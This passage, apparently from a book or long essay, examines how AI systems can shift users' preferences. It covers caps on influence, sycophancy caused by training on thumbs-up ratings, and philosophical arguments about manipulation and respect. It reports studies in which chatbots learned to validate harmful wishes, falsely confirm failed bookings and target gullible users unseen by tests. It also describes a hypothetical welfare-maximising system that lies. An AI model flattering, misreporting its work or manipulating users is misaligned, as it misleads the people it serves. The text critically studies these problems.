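Kanwal and Tran think influence is unavoidable and often desirable, and they criticise the unambiguous-improvement rule because following it would so often mean doing nothing. They would let a system pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being within limits, including a cap on how much it changes the person's preferences.

At each time t, they measure the gap Δ(t) between the person's expected preferences under the system's policy and under a baseline policy. The system has to satisfy two conditions:

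Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B

Δ(t) ≤ δ at every t

The first limits the total change over the period, and the second is meant to limit its speed. Kanwal and Tran suggest that the baseline for an educational system could be a human tutor rather than inaction. The choice of baseline can make a large difference. Suppose a pupil's interest in mathematics, on a scale from 0 to 10, would develop as follows.

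| Week | No tutor | Human tutor | AI tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| 4 | 3 | 6 | 7 |

Compared with no tutor, the AI tutor's weekly gaps are 1, 2, 4 and 4, a total of 11. Compared with a human tutor, they are 0, 0, 1 and 1, a total of 2. A limit of B = 5 therefore forbids the lessons if the baseline is no tutor, but allows them if it is a human tutor.

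Each baseline assumes that some course of development is acceptable. A baseline of no intervention assumes that the person would do well enough if left alone. Kanwal and Tran admit that this is wrong for someone whose existing path involves addiction or violence, where respecting the baseline would leave the harm in place. The human-tutor baseline assumes that human tutors influence pupils in roughly the right way and to the right extent. If tutors tend to put girls off mathematics, an AI tutor that did the same would show no gap from the baseline.

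The formulas also have some odd effects. The second condition restricts how far the person is from the baseline, so it does not really limit speed. With δ = 4, the AI tutor could raise the pupil's interest from 3 to 7 in the first week. A limit on how much the gap grows from one week to the next would come closer to the stated aim. The first condition counts a lasting change again at every step, so an interest in mathematics that lasts uses up more of the allowance than one that fades by the summer. And because the gap compares averages, a system that was equally likely to raise or lower the pupil's interest by 3 points could show no gap, even though it would have influenced her under Carroll and colleagues' definition.

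A cap on the size of the change also doesn't distinguish between methods. If an open argument moved people further than a covert campaign did, a cap could forbid the argument and allow the campaign, although most people would probably object more to the campaign. A cap therefore works better as an addition to rules about honesty than as a substitute for them.

Enforcing any cap requires measuring preferences, which are unstable even when no system is trying to change them. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and repeated six of the comparisons within and across sessions over up to two weeks. The 404 people who completed at least three sessions gave a different answer to the same comparison about 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the choice was hard. Some seemed to be simplifying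 how they decided, while others' answers just varied. Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow a change that comes from reflection and ignore one that comes from tiredness, but often you can't tell which it is from the answers alone.

With this much variation, a company could not reliably detect a small shift that the system caused in one user. It could detect an average shift by randomly assigning some users to a version that tries not to influence them and comparing the two groups, but this would not show whether any particular person had gone past the cap.

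The comparison group would be influenced too. People whom Allcott and colleagues paid to leave Facebook spent most of the time they gained on other apps. If every company compares its product with a world full of similar products, each could stay within its cap while together they changed people's preferences a lot.

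## AI assistants trained on their users' approval

A recommender system has to infer from clicks whether people like what it shows them, but a chatbot's developer can ask them directly, with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer. Suppose the lonely man asks a chatbot whether he was right about the quarrel with his friend. He may well press thumbs-up if it replies that he did nothing wrong, and he may press thumbs-down if it suggests that he apologise, even though an apology might get him his friend back. A chatbot trained on many such ratings would tend towards sycophancy, which means agreeing with, flattering or validating people beyond what is warranted.

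### From a thumbs-up to a reward

Paid raters usually compare two answers to the same question, but users normally see and rate only one. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) explains why companies still want users' ratings. They are free, keep arriving after release, and could help a company tailor its chatbot to each person. Higher ratings also benefit the company commercially, because satisfied users tend to use the product more.

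Williams and colleagues trained a chatbot with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which can learn from individual ratings. The chatbot talks to users, and the developer picks out the conversations with especially good and especially bad ratings. Training then makes replies like those in the highly rated conversations more likely and replies like those in the poorly rated ones less likely. The cycle repeats with the updated chatbot.

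Even a slight preference for flattery can have a large effect over many rounds of training. Suppose 10% of a chatbot's replies are flattering, and users approve of 60% of those but only 50% of the candid ones. If each round scales the share of each kind of reply in proportion to its approval rate, flattering replies would make up about 12% of the total after one round, half after 12 rounds and 90% after 24.

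Real training doesn't follow this rule exactly, because developers usually combine approval with other signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists several signals the company considers for ChatGPT, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, as well as whether users like them. How much a chatbot learns to flatter users therefore depends on how much weight approval gets.

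### Approval without benefit

Williams and colleagues give several reasons why a user's rating can mislead, even though it is more deliberate than the clicks used to rank content by engagement. One is that people like validation, and may prefer a reply that supports their own view even after reading a good argument against it.

People also judge an answer before they know its consequences. The lonely man can rate advice within seconds, but he may need weeks to find out whether it helped, and by then he is unlikely to change his rating.

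Users also cannot see everything the system does. If a chatbot tries to book a flight and the booking tool fails, the user sees only what the chatbot reports. If it falsely confirms the booking, the user may give it a thumbs-up and not find out about the failure until they reach the airport. A few users might also reward harmful replies to make the chatbot produce more of them.

These problems need different solutions. Asking people for a second rating a month later would help with delayed consequences, and showing them the booking tool's log would help with hidden actions. Neither would help much when someone knows a reply is flattering and still prefers it.

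### Simulated users

Williams and colleagues tested what training on such ratings could do to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta that already had safety training. The same model played the users and supplied their ratings, except that OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini rated the advice about risky acts. The table shows the four kinds of conversation.

| Conversation | What the simulated users rewarded | What the chatbot learned |
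|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage the wish |
| Booking a trip | Replies that did not mention a booking error | To report a false success, or cast doubt on the trip |
| Advice about a risky act | Advice that led them to try the act, which they then enjoyed | To leave out the risks |
| Political questions | Agreement with their views | To agree even with extreme views |

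These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training. In the first version all the users gave ratings of this kind, which is unrealistic for therapy-style conversations because many people would value a hard truth. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy-style part with a mix of users. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful validation, the chatbot learned to give it to them while still giving the others appropriate advice.

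A made-up example shows why such a small group can be enough. Suppose 2% of users are easily led, and approve of 20% of candid replies and 90% of harmful ones. The other users approve of 80% of candid replies and 10% of harmful ones.

| What the chatbot does | Approval from ordinary users | Approval from easily led users | Overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candid with everyone | 80% | 20% | 78.8% |
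| Harmful validation for everyone | 10% | 90% | 11.6% |
| Harmful validation only for the easily led | 80% | 90% | 80.2% |

If the chatbot had to treat everyone alike, the ordinary users would protect the others. Once it can distinguish the two groups, it gets the highest approval by giving each group what that group rewards. The behaviour is also hard to catch. Someone who read 100 random conversations would have about a 13% chance of seeing no harmful ones. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often gave the manipulative chatbots scores no worse than before training.

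The experiment shows what training can produce if people rate this way, but not how many people do. Williams and colleagues wrote the preference for harmful replies into the simulated users' instructions, and they admit that the setting in which users enjoy a harmful act is unrealistic. Each conversation lasted only one or two exchanges. The easily led users had background descriptions implying that they were gullible or depended on the chatbot. Real people don't come with such descriptions, although an assistant that remembers months of conversations may have plenty of similar evidence.

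Williams and colleagues also tried to prevent the harm by adding safety examples to the training and by using other models to filter out problematic conversations. These measures helped in some settings and backfired in others. Sometimes the chatbot learned subtler manipulation, or scored better on safety tests even though much of the harmful behaviour remained.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

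A few months later, users of a real product saw a milder version of the problem. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model it used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first post on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

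The company changed the model's standing instructions because of what it had seen by Sunday 27 April. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

In its second post, OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but the company's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

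Changes that pass when tested separately can fail when combined, as a hypothetical example illustrates. Suppose a candid reply scores 9 for quality and 6 for approval, while a flattering one scores 7 for quality and 9 for approval. Each reply's reward is a weighted average of its two scores.

| Weight on approval | Reward for the candid reply | Reward for the flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (before the update) | 8.4 | 7.4 |
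| 35% (either of two changes) | 7.95 | 7.7 |
| 50% (both changes) | 7.5 | 8 |

The candid reply still does better under either change alone, so testing each change separately would reveal no problem. Together, the changes make flattery the better strategy, even though nobody's opinion of either reply has changed.

OpenAI's tests before the release mostly gave favourable results. The automated tests looked good, but none that could have delayed the release measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the model also seemed to like it. That trial relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, direct comparisons and usage patterns, so it largely measured the approval that the training had just raised. Unlike Gao and colleagues' experiments, the trial had no separate gold score to check that approval against.

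The closest substitute was a group of expert testers, some of whom said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. It promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block future releases even when the metrics are good.

This is a company's account of its own mistake, and it does not separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes. The episode shows that user feedback can also help to expose sycophancy, since it was among the signals OpenAI monitored that weekend. People may therefore keep crude flattery in check by noticing it and complaining. They would be less likely to do so when a reply merely took their side in a quarrel.

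In its first post, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This could help when an answer's effects take time to appear. But as Carroll and colleagues showed for recommender systems, training over a longer horizon can also reward a system for changing what satisfies the user.

### Advice about a quarrel

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied people in much the same position as the lonely man. They first examined how often 11 AI models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, affirmed what a user had done. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and several companies have since replaced theirs.

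Overall, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In one test, Cheng and colleagues selected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had ruled against the writer in every selected post, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of them on average.

The 51% figure is hard to interpret because a coin toss would side with the writer in 50% of cases. The test on ordinary requests for advice is better evidence because it compares the models with human advisers who answered similar questions. Its main weakness is that Cheng and colleagues counted only replies that explicitly affirmed or rejected the user's action, which left 885 of 3,027 replies for a typical model.

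Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments on how such replies affect people. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. One of these also varied whether participants believed a person or an AI had written the reply. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives for eight rounds with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their actions as either justified or unjustified.

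The table shows the estimated effect of the supportive version compared with the critical one, in points on scales from 1 to 7.

| Outcome | Imagined dispute (804 people) | Imagined dispute, source varied (801 people) | Own conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
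| Likelihood of asking again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported the first and third of these experiments, with 1,604 participants, in an earlier version of the paper. The second experiment brought the total to 2,405.

Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute. About 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received support. Knowing that a reply came from an AI made people trust it less but did not reduce its effect on their judgement. Some participants described the supportive model as objective or honest, though it had only repeated their own view.

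The experiments had no neutral version, partly because people often took neutral replies as approval. The differences in the table may therefore come partly from criticism making people doubt themselves, as well as from the effect of approval. In the third experiment, nobody could check who had been right in the conflict, and some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. Cheng and colleagues also measured what people intended to do about the conflict, not whether they later did it.

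These doubts apply less to the higher ratings, which matter most for training. People gave better ratings to the version that took their side, whoever was right in the conflict. A developer who trained on those ratings would push the model to side with users even when they were in the wrong.

### Wanting the truth and choosing agreement

What people say they want from AI assistants differs from what they reward with their approval. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) cites an international survey in which truthfulness was the value people most often said they wanted from AI. *Designed to Agree* describes another survey, in which respondents wanted chatbots to challenge and correct them more.

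Users' choices are less consistent with this. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes an experiment in which 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic AI, a neutral one and a challenging one. Asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, when a third would be expected by chance. Those who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. They may have known what they were choosing. But 45.4% chose one of the other two, and a chatbot trained on average approval would follow the majority and serve these people less well.

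The paper's other studies concern how sycophantic AI can, over time, make talking to people feel more effortful and less satisfying. If it does, a chatbot could change how its users compare it with their friends, and its approval ratings might rise even if it did not improve.

Hall and Hart's 2026 experiment in *Computers in Human Behavior* included an ordinary chatbot, which Cheng and colleagues' experiments did not. According to Lee's Korean article *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (2026), 438 people each chose a relationship problem they cared about and discussed it with a chatbot that validated their views, one that challenged them, or a popular model with its default behaviour.

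People who talked to the validating chatbot enjoyed the conversation more and were more eager to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more, wrote longer messages and explained their thinking in more depth. The default chatbot had much the same effects as the validating one.

Lee points out that the experiment did not test whether anyone made a better decision. Participants' sense of having learned something is also self-reported, and people may write at length because they are defending themselves. The result still matters because people act on what chatbots tell them. Lee cites a South Korean survey of 1,019 recent users of generative AI, 44.1% of whom had used it for mental health or counselling. Of that group, 17.8% said they had made a major decision, such as leaving a job or a partner, on an AI's advice.

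### Sycophancy in 2026

Newer measurements suggest that the problem persists, though its size depends on the test. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) examined conversations with people who were weighing 30 different decisions. On average, 62% of the considerations that an unmodified chatbot raised supported the way the person was already leaning, and the share was above half for 28 of the 30 decisions. The chatbot still raised a good number of points against the user's side, so a user who read its replies carefully would have seen both sides.

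Assistants do worse in tests that dispute their correct answers. *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist* (Illingworth, 2026) describes a November report by UNESCO and University College London, in which researchers disputed 15 models' correct answers to questions about climate change. All 15 models gave up a significant share of those answers, mostly at the first objection. The report does not give separate results for each model, so Illingworth held 27 conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and one of the three gave way.

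Instructions can reduce sycophancy considerably, at least in simulations. Lee reports a test of eight models in 1,280 simulated conversations with people who held delusional beliefs. Telling the models not to reinforce a belief just to please the user cut the number of replies that affirmed a delusion by 73.8%. This suggests that sycophancy is not inherent in how chatbots work. But if a company makes its chatbot less agreeable, some users may like it less.

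### Approval in Claude conversations

Experiments can show what a sycophantic reply does to people, but not how often such replies occur in ordinary use. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. To protect users' privacy, the researchers, some of whom work at Anthropic, had Claude models classify and summarise the conversations instead of reading them themselves.

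They looked for what they call disempowerment potential, meaning that a conversation might lead someone to believe something false, to hand over moral judgements to the AI, or to hand over actions that ought to express their own values. The word "potential" is important because a transcript rarely shows a person's values. For example, someone who asks Claude to write a message ending a relationship may send exactly what they meant to say.

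Severe cases were rare. The most common form, severe potential to distort someone's beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Sharma and colleagues calculate that at this rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases. The risk varied by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

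When beliefs were at risk, Claude was more likely to endorse what the user already thought than to invent something false. For example, some users suspected that people were watching or persecuting them, and Claude agreed emphatically. Many of these users kept asking for reassurance and built on each answer, so the claims often grew during the conversation.

Sharma and colleagues then examined more than 500,000 other conversations that users had rated. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three forms of disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Some conversations also contained signs that the harm had already happened, and their ratings depended on the type of harm.

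| What had apparently happened | Approval compared with the average |
|---|---|
| The user had adopted a false belief | Higher |
| The user had made a judgement that did not fit their own values | Much lower |
| The user had acted against their own values | Much lower |

The lower ratings probably reflect regret. Some users had sent a partner or relative a message Claude had drafted, then came back to say it didn't sound like them or that they should have trusted their own intuition. People who had adopted a false belief mostly still held it, so they had no reason to complain. If people can judge only the consequences they have seen, their ratings can reveal harms they recognise in time but may reward harms they never notice.

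The ratings do not prove that people liked these conversations because of the risk. Users choose which conversations to rate, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different reply. Some may also want to delegate decisions, which is not always a mistake. But the method misses anyone who regretted a decision and never returned to say so, and it could not link one person's separate conversations.

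The researchers also tested whether Anthropic's training would amplify the problem. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and selected those that scored highest on a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Choosing from more replies did not much change how often the selected ones were disempowering. This is a better result than one might expect from the raw ratings, but a reward model meant to protect users should have made such replies rarer.

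### Companionship and support

Some people use chatbots for company. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters. Only 11.8% said companionship was their main reason for using it, but 51% described their chatbot as something like a friend, companion or partner.

People who used chatbots mainly for companionship scored 0.48 points lower on the study's well-being scale than otherwise similar users who used chatbots just as intensively. The gap was larger among those who used chatbots more intensively or told them more about themselves. Across all participants, however, more intensive use was associated with higher well-being. A company that measured only usage could therefore conclude that its product was doing people good, and miss the group it might be harming.

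Stanford HAI announced a study by Zhang and colleagues in *Nature Human Behaviour* under the headline *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026). The headline goes further than the evidence, because a single survey cannot show whether companion chatbots make people lonely or lonely people seek them out, and the researchers offer both explanations. They found that people with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to use chatbots for company, and they found no sign that this made up for the missing relationships.

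A study that followed adults in four English-speaking countries for 12 months suggests that both explanations may be partly right. Loneliness seemed to lead people to chatbots, and using them for company may then have made the loneliness worse (Hedrih, 2026, *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*). Following the same people over time helps to establish which came first, but it is weaker evidence than an experiment, because something else, such as a divorce, could both increase a person's chatbot use and make them lonelier over the following months.

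Chatbots can also help people. Zhang and colleagues cite studies in which using one improved people's mood or reduced their loneliness in the short term, and others in which chatbots designed for psychological support had good results. Cheng and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which people who believed conspiracy theories talked with an AI that disagreed with them, and this durably reduced their belief, the opposite of what happened to Bob.

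A chatbot can also support a person's feelings without supporting whatever they want to do. *Managing Anger* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,208 people recalled something at work that had made them angry. They then talked to a partner they believed was either a person or an AI, and the partner tried to help them see the event differently. For some, the partner also validated their emotions. A chatbot could similarly acknowledge that the quarrel hurt the lonely man and then suggest that he ring his friend. He might give that reply a thumbs-up too, but the rating would not show whether he liked the sympathy or the suggestion.

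## Whether a person may be treated as a quantity to maximise

A thumbs-up does not show whether a chatbot's reply did the lonely man any good. Suppose the developers built a system that measured his welfare perfectly, on whichever account of welfare is correct, and could predict how anything it said would affect him. Goodhart's law would not apply, because there would be no gap between the measure and the goal. Some people would still object to how the system treated him.

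Suppose the man has told the system that he doesn't want to discuss his friend. The system works out that ringing the friend would improve the man's life, and it has three ways to get him to ring.

| What the system could do | Chance that he rings |
|---|---|
| Give him its honest reasons | 50% |
| Keep raising the subject until he gives in | 60% |
| Tell him, falsely, that his friend has been asking after him | 70% |

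A call would do him the same good in each case, even allowing for his irritation at the nagging and the risk that he discovers the lie. A maximiser therefore tells the lie. If the lie wrongs him, it can't be because it made his life worse.

### The argument from respect

One explanation is that the system does not respect him. The argument has three premises:

1. A maximiser chooses between acts only by their effect on the quantity it maximises.
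2. The person's reasons, consent and refusal then affect its choice only as causes that raise the quantity or obstacles that hold it down.
3. Respect for a person requires giving these things weight in themselves.

It follows that to maximise a person, even for that person's own good, is to fail to respect them.

The man might not want to talk because his friend once betrayed a confidence. His sister would consider whether that was a good reason to stay away, while the system calculates only how mentioning the betrayal would change the chance of a call. Claudia Mills, a philosopher quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), describes manipulators as interested in "reasons not as logical justifiers but as causal levers". That description would fit the system even if it told the man the truth, because it would do so only when the truth was most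 likely to lead to a call.

If welfare consists of satisfied preferences, a refusal is more than an obstacle, because the man's wish to be left alone is one of the wishes the system has to satisfy, and ignoring it directly lowers the quantity. But it is still only one wish among many, and the system could avoid the loss by getting him to stop minding. Normally, if he tells a visitor to go, the visitor should go, even if the man would have enjoyed the visit.

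### Kant and acting for someone's good

The best-known source for the idea that people deserve this kind of respect is Immanuel Kant's formula of humanity, from 1785, under which we must treat humanity, in ourselves and in others, "always at the same time as an end, never merely as a means". Kant did not object to all use of other people. Customers and waiters, for example, use each other to get meals and tips. It is hard to say when someone uses another person *merely* as a means, and harder here because the system's only purpose is the man's own good.

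The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means* compares several answers, which lead to different conclusions about the lonely man. On one account, I use you merely as a means if you could not rationally share my end, because achieving it would defeat some aim that you are unwilling to give up. The man may well want his friend back. If so, he can share the system's end, and this account does not count the lie as using him merely as a means.

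The philosopher Onora O'Neill asks instead whether the other person could consent, which requires that they could prevent the act by refusing. The lie fails this test because the man doesn't know that there is anything to refuse. But by this test, it also seems wrong for someone to lie to his sister-in-law to keep his wife's birthday party a surprise, or for a passer-by to resuscitate an unconscious jogger.

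Pauline Kleingeld's 2020 account is the hardest for a maximiser to satisfy. She holds that you use someone merely as a means unless you make the use conditional on their actual consent, as a matter of principle. The system would fail this test even if the man agreed to everything it did, because it would have gone ahead without his agreement whenever that scored higher. One objection is that her account implies that a doctor wrongs an unconscious patient by including him in a study of an experimental treatment, even if nothing else could save his life. Paul Formosa would make exceptions for people who are unable to consent and for people whom reason requires to consent, perhaps to save their own lives. The first exception is easy to accept, but the second could let the system override anyone it judged to be unreasonable.

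Massimo Renzo, writing about manipulation for someone's own good, accepts that a person who manipulates you towards a goal you already have is treating your happiness as an end. But the manipulator does not treat you as free to decide whether and how to pursue that goal. This seems the best description of what is wrong with the lie. It also fits Kant's requirement to treat people as ends, which he adds to his ban on merely using them. We can fail to treat people as ends without using them, for example by showing them contempt.

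### Counting autonomy

A defender of maximising could reply that a perfect measure would include autonomy, meaning a person's control over their own life, so the designers could count lying and nagging as losses. If a call is worth 100 points to the man and either method subtracts 30 points, the expected value is 50 for honesty, 40 for lying and 30 for nagging, so the system is honest. If a call is worth 200 points, the expected value is 100 for honesty, 110 for lying and 90 for nagging, so the system lies again.

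That objection is not decisive, because few philosophers think manipulation is wrong however much is at stake. The usual counterexample is an interrogator who manipulates a terrorist into revealing where she has hidden a bomb. Many hold that manipulation is wrong *pro tanto*, meaning that there is always a reason against it, which other reasons can outweigh. A fixed penalty likewise always counts against manipulation but can be outweighed.

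A more serious problem is that a system can increase a person's total autonomy by violating it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulation describes a teacher who manipulates a student into taking a class that later gives her more careers to choose from and makes her better at reflecting on her own choices. A system that maximised the student's lifetime autonomy would manipulate her too whenever the gain in autonomy was larger than the loss. Someone who respects her autonomy lets her choose the class herself, even if manipulating her would give her more choices later.

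The designers could avoid such trades by penalising the system for its own lies so heavily that no later benefit could outweigh one. It would then act just as if it had a rule against lying. If they added similar penalties for pressuring people and ignoring refusals, the only thing left to object to would be the calculation behind its conduct. Derek Parfit's example of a gangster suggests that the calculation may not matter much. The gangster regards a barista as a mere tool for getting coffee and would treat her in whatever way suited him, but he pays for his coffee and leaves, and does her no wrong. If bad attitudes alone don't wrong people, a calculation inside a computer program presumably doesn't either.

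This reply succeeds, but it is a large concession, because the number that the system maximises no longer measures how well the man's life is going. It combines his welfare with a record of the system's own conduct, and the system respects him because of that record.

### Maximising within limits

The same result is easier to describe as a side constraint, a limit on what one may do even to bring about more good. The system could maximise the man's welfare without deceiving him, pressuring him or doing anything he has refused. HeartSteps already has a simple constraint of this kind, since it never sends a prompt to someone who seems to be driving. A constrained system does not choose acts only by their effect on the quantity, so the argument from respect, as it stands, does not apply to it.

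But a constrained maximiser still searches for the best act that its rules allow. If it may not override a refusal, it can get a yes by asking when the person is tired, or by describing its plan so blandly that they see nothing to refuse. Even if the person's welfare is measured perfectly, a yes is only a proxy for consent, so Goodhart's law applies to it too.

Tightening the rule to forbid the system from weakening the man's ability to refuse would still let it exploit tiredness it had not caused. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on using people raises a similar objection to the view that I use you merely as a means if I have made you unable to consent. That view would not cover a man who assaulted someone whom a stranger had drugged. A workable rule therefore has to cover how the person came to agree as well as whether they agreed, which requires distinguishing manipulation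 from honest persuasion.

### The consequentialist reply

Consequentialists, who judge acts only by their results, reject the premise that consent and refusal have weight in themselves. They can still explain why we should usually respect a refusal. Most people know their own lives better than others do, resent interference, and stop trusting those who deceive them. A perfect measure would already include all of this. If the lie still comes out ahead, a consequentialist can argue that the system's honesty makes the man less likely to get his friend back and benefits nobody.

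This reply is stronger here than in the standard cases. If a surgeon kills a patient and uses the organs to save five others, their survival does not compensate the patient. But the lonely man whom the system deceives is also the person who benefits. An objection to the lie therefore can't be that it is unfair between people, and has to rest on his authority over his own life.

The best support for that authority comes from comparing two men whose lives go equally well. Both ring their friends, one after the system gives him honest reasons and the other after it tells him a lie that he never discovers. A consequentialist who cares only about welfare has to say that the system's method does not matter, but most people would say that honesty was better. The consequentialist may reply that this intuition comes from ordinary life, where lies often come out, much as some philosophers explain away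 people's refusal to enter the experience machine.

Neither side can prove its case by examples alone. But the comparison makes it plausible that we have some reason to prefer honesty apart from its results. It doesn't show that this reason always outweighs others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a case in which one person, given no chance to object, is used to save a million from a nuclear attack, and some philosophers think that would be permissible.

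### What counts as manipulation

A rule against manipulation needs an account of what manipulation is. Most accounts fall into three families, each of which has trouble with some ordinary cases.

| Account | What manipulation is | A case it has trouble with |
|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason | Influence that escapes the person's conscious reasoning | Nagging, which people notice all too well |
| Trickery | Leading someone into a false belief, a misplaced emotion or another faulty state of mind | Peer pressure that involves no deception |
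| Pressure | Making it costly to refuse, though not so costly as to be coercion | A lie that puts no pressure on anyone |

The system's lie to the lonely man counts as manipulation under the first two accounts, while the nagging counts only under the third. Widening the first account to cover every non-rational influence would include too much. It would cover showing smokers graphic pictures of diseased lungs, which work partly through disgust, and dressing up for a job interview to make an impression that one day's clothes can't really justify, though neither is obviously manipulative.

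Manipulation could be defined as either trickery or pressure, but that leaves open what the two have in common. Robert Noggle suggests that both work by causing mistakes. Trickery gives people faulty beliefs or feelings, and pressure gets them to act against their own better judgement. Shlomo Cohen argues that no definition is possible and that influences are more or less manipulative depending on how closely they resemble the clearest examples. If he is right, designers can't give a system an exact rule for telling manipulation from other kinds of influence.

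A perfect measure creates a further difficulty. The man has good reason to ring his friend and the lie gets him to do it, so it may seem odd to call that a mistake. On Renzo's definition, manipulation interferes with a person's efforts to respond to their reasons, and it can do this by getting them to do the right thing for the wrong reason. The man rings because he believes something false about his friend, instead of because he values the friendship, as he should.

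Many accounts also require an intention to manipulate, which software may not have. An algorithm that tries out thousands of messages and keeps the most effective could end up using guilt trips that nobody planned. Michael Klenk's account avoids this problem by defining manipulators as those who don't care whether their method shows the other person real reasons. A pure maximiser fits this description almost perfectly, since it uses good reasons only when they work. But it would then be manipulating someone even when it gave them true and relevant reasons, which seems too strong. Klenk's account may be better for judging how a system selects its messages than for judging any one message.

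Sarah Buss doubts that manipulation has much to do with autonomy. She points out that manipulators usually leave people to make their own choices, and that courtship often involves some manipulation and may even require it. The man does choose for himself to ring, but a false belief makes him less able to pursue what he values in his own way, which is a loss of control in an ordinary sense.

### Nudges and people's own judgement

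The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein introduced the term "nudge" for a subtle, non-coercive change in how a choice is presented, intended to help people choose better. A canteen might put fruit at eye level, or a surgeon might say that an operation has a 90% survival rate rather than a 10% death rate. Thaler and Sunstein hold that nudges should leave people better off in their own judgement rather than the nudger's.

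Defenders add that some influence is unavoidable, because a canteen has to put some food at eye level. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds with the example of a man on a crowded train. He can't avoid bumping into people, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes.

The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch object to the method, though they think some nudges are justified. A nudge leaves all the options open, but when it exploits flaws in how people decide, it reduces their control over their own deliberation. They think that using such flaws systematically threatens people's liberty in a broad sense. This concern is greater for a personal AI system than for a canteen, because a canteen has one arrangement for everybody, which customers can see, while the system could choose the wording and timing of every message to suit one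 person's weaknesses.

The economist Robert Sugden objects to Thaler and Sunstein's standard. Suppose a woman takes cake when the cake is in front and fruit when the fruit is in front. Thaler and Sunstein can call one of these choices an error only if she has a stable preference beneath both, belonging to what Sugden calls an inner rational agent. He sees little psychological evidence that people contain one. The woman may like both and choose whichever catches her eye. A planner who moves the fruit forward and claims to follow the woman's judgement may then be imposing his own.

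Sugden's criticism gives a reason to doubt that a perfect measure of welfare could exist, at least if welfare depends on preferences. If we assume such a measure anyway, his criticism no longer applies, but Hausman and Welch's does, because a system could be right about what a person would choose on reflection without giving them any part in the reflecting.

### Four cases

Suppose an app steers a smoker towards quitting without telling him. It delays messages from the colleagues he smokes with and fills his news feed with true stories about lung disease. He believes nothing false and feels no pressure, so this is clearly wrong only on the account based on hidden influence. If he has decided to go on smoking, the app overrides a decision about his own life, and the argument from respect fully applies. If he wants to quit, the app could ask him first, so its secrecy needs some further excuse.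 Showing him the same stories openly would be much easier to defend, because he could decide how much attention to give them.

The case is different when someone has asked for help keeping a resolution. The woman who told her AI assistant to refuse later requests for unhealthy food has authorised the refusal. The assistant does not manipulate her by declining to order her burger, because she knows what it is doing and can ring the restaurant herself, but it would manipulate her if it said the restaurant had closed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a harder case. A woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner is tempted to go back, and a friend manipulates her into staying away. This seems right on balance, but it would have been better for him to find an honest way.

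An earlier resolution should not bind someone forever. If the woman's doctor has since told her to gain weight, her old instruction no longer reflects what she cares about. A reasonable arrangement might let her cancel that instruction after a one-day delay she had agreed to at the start. A pure maximiser would give no authority to either her old instruction or her new one, and would hold her to the resolution exactly when doing so raised her score.

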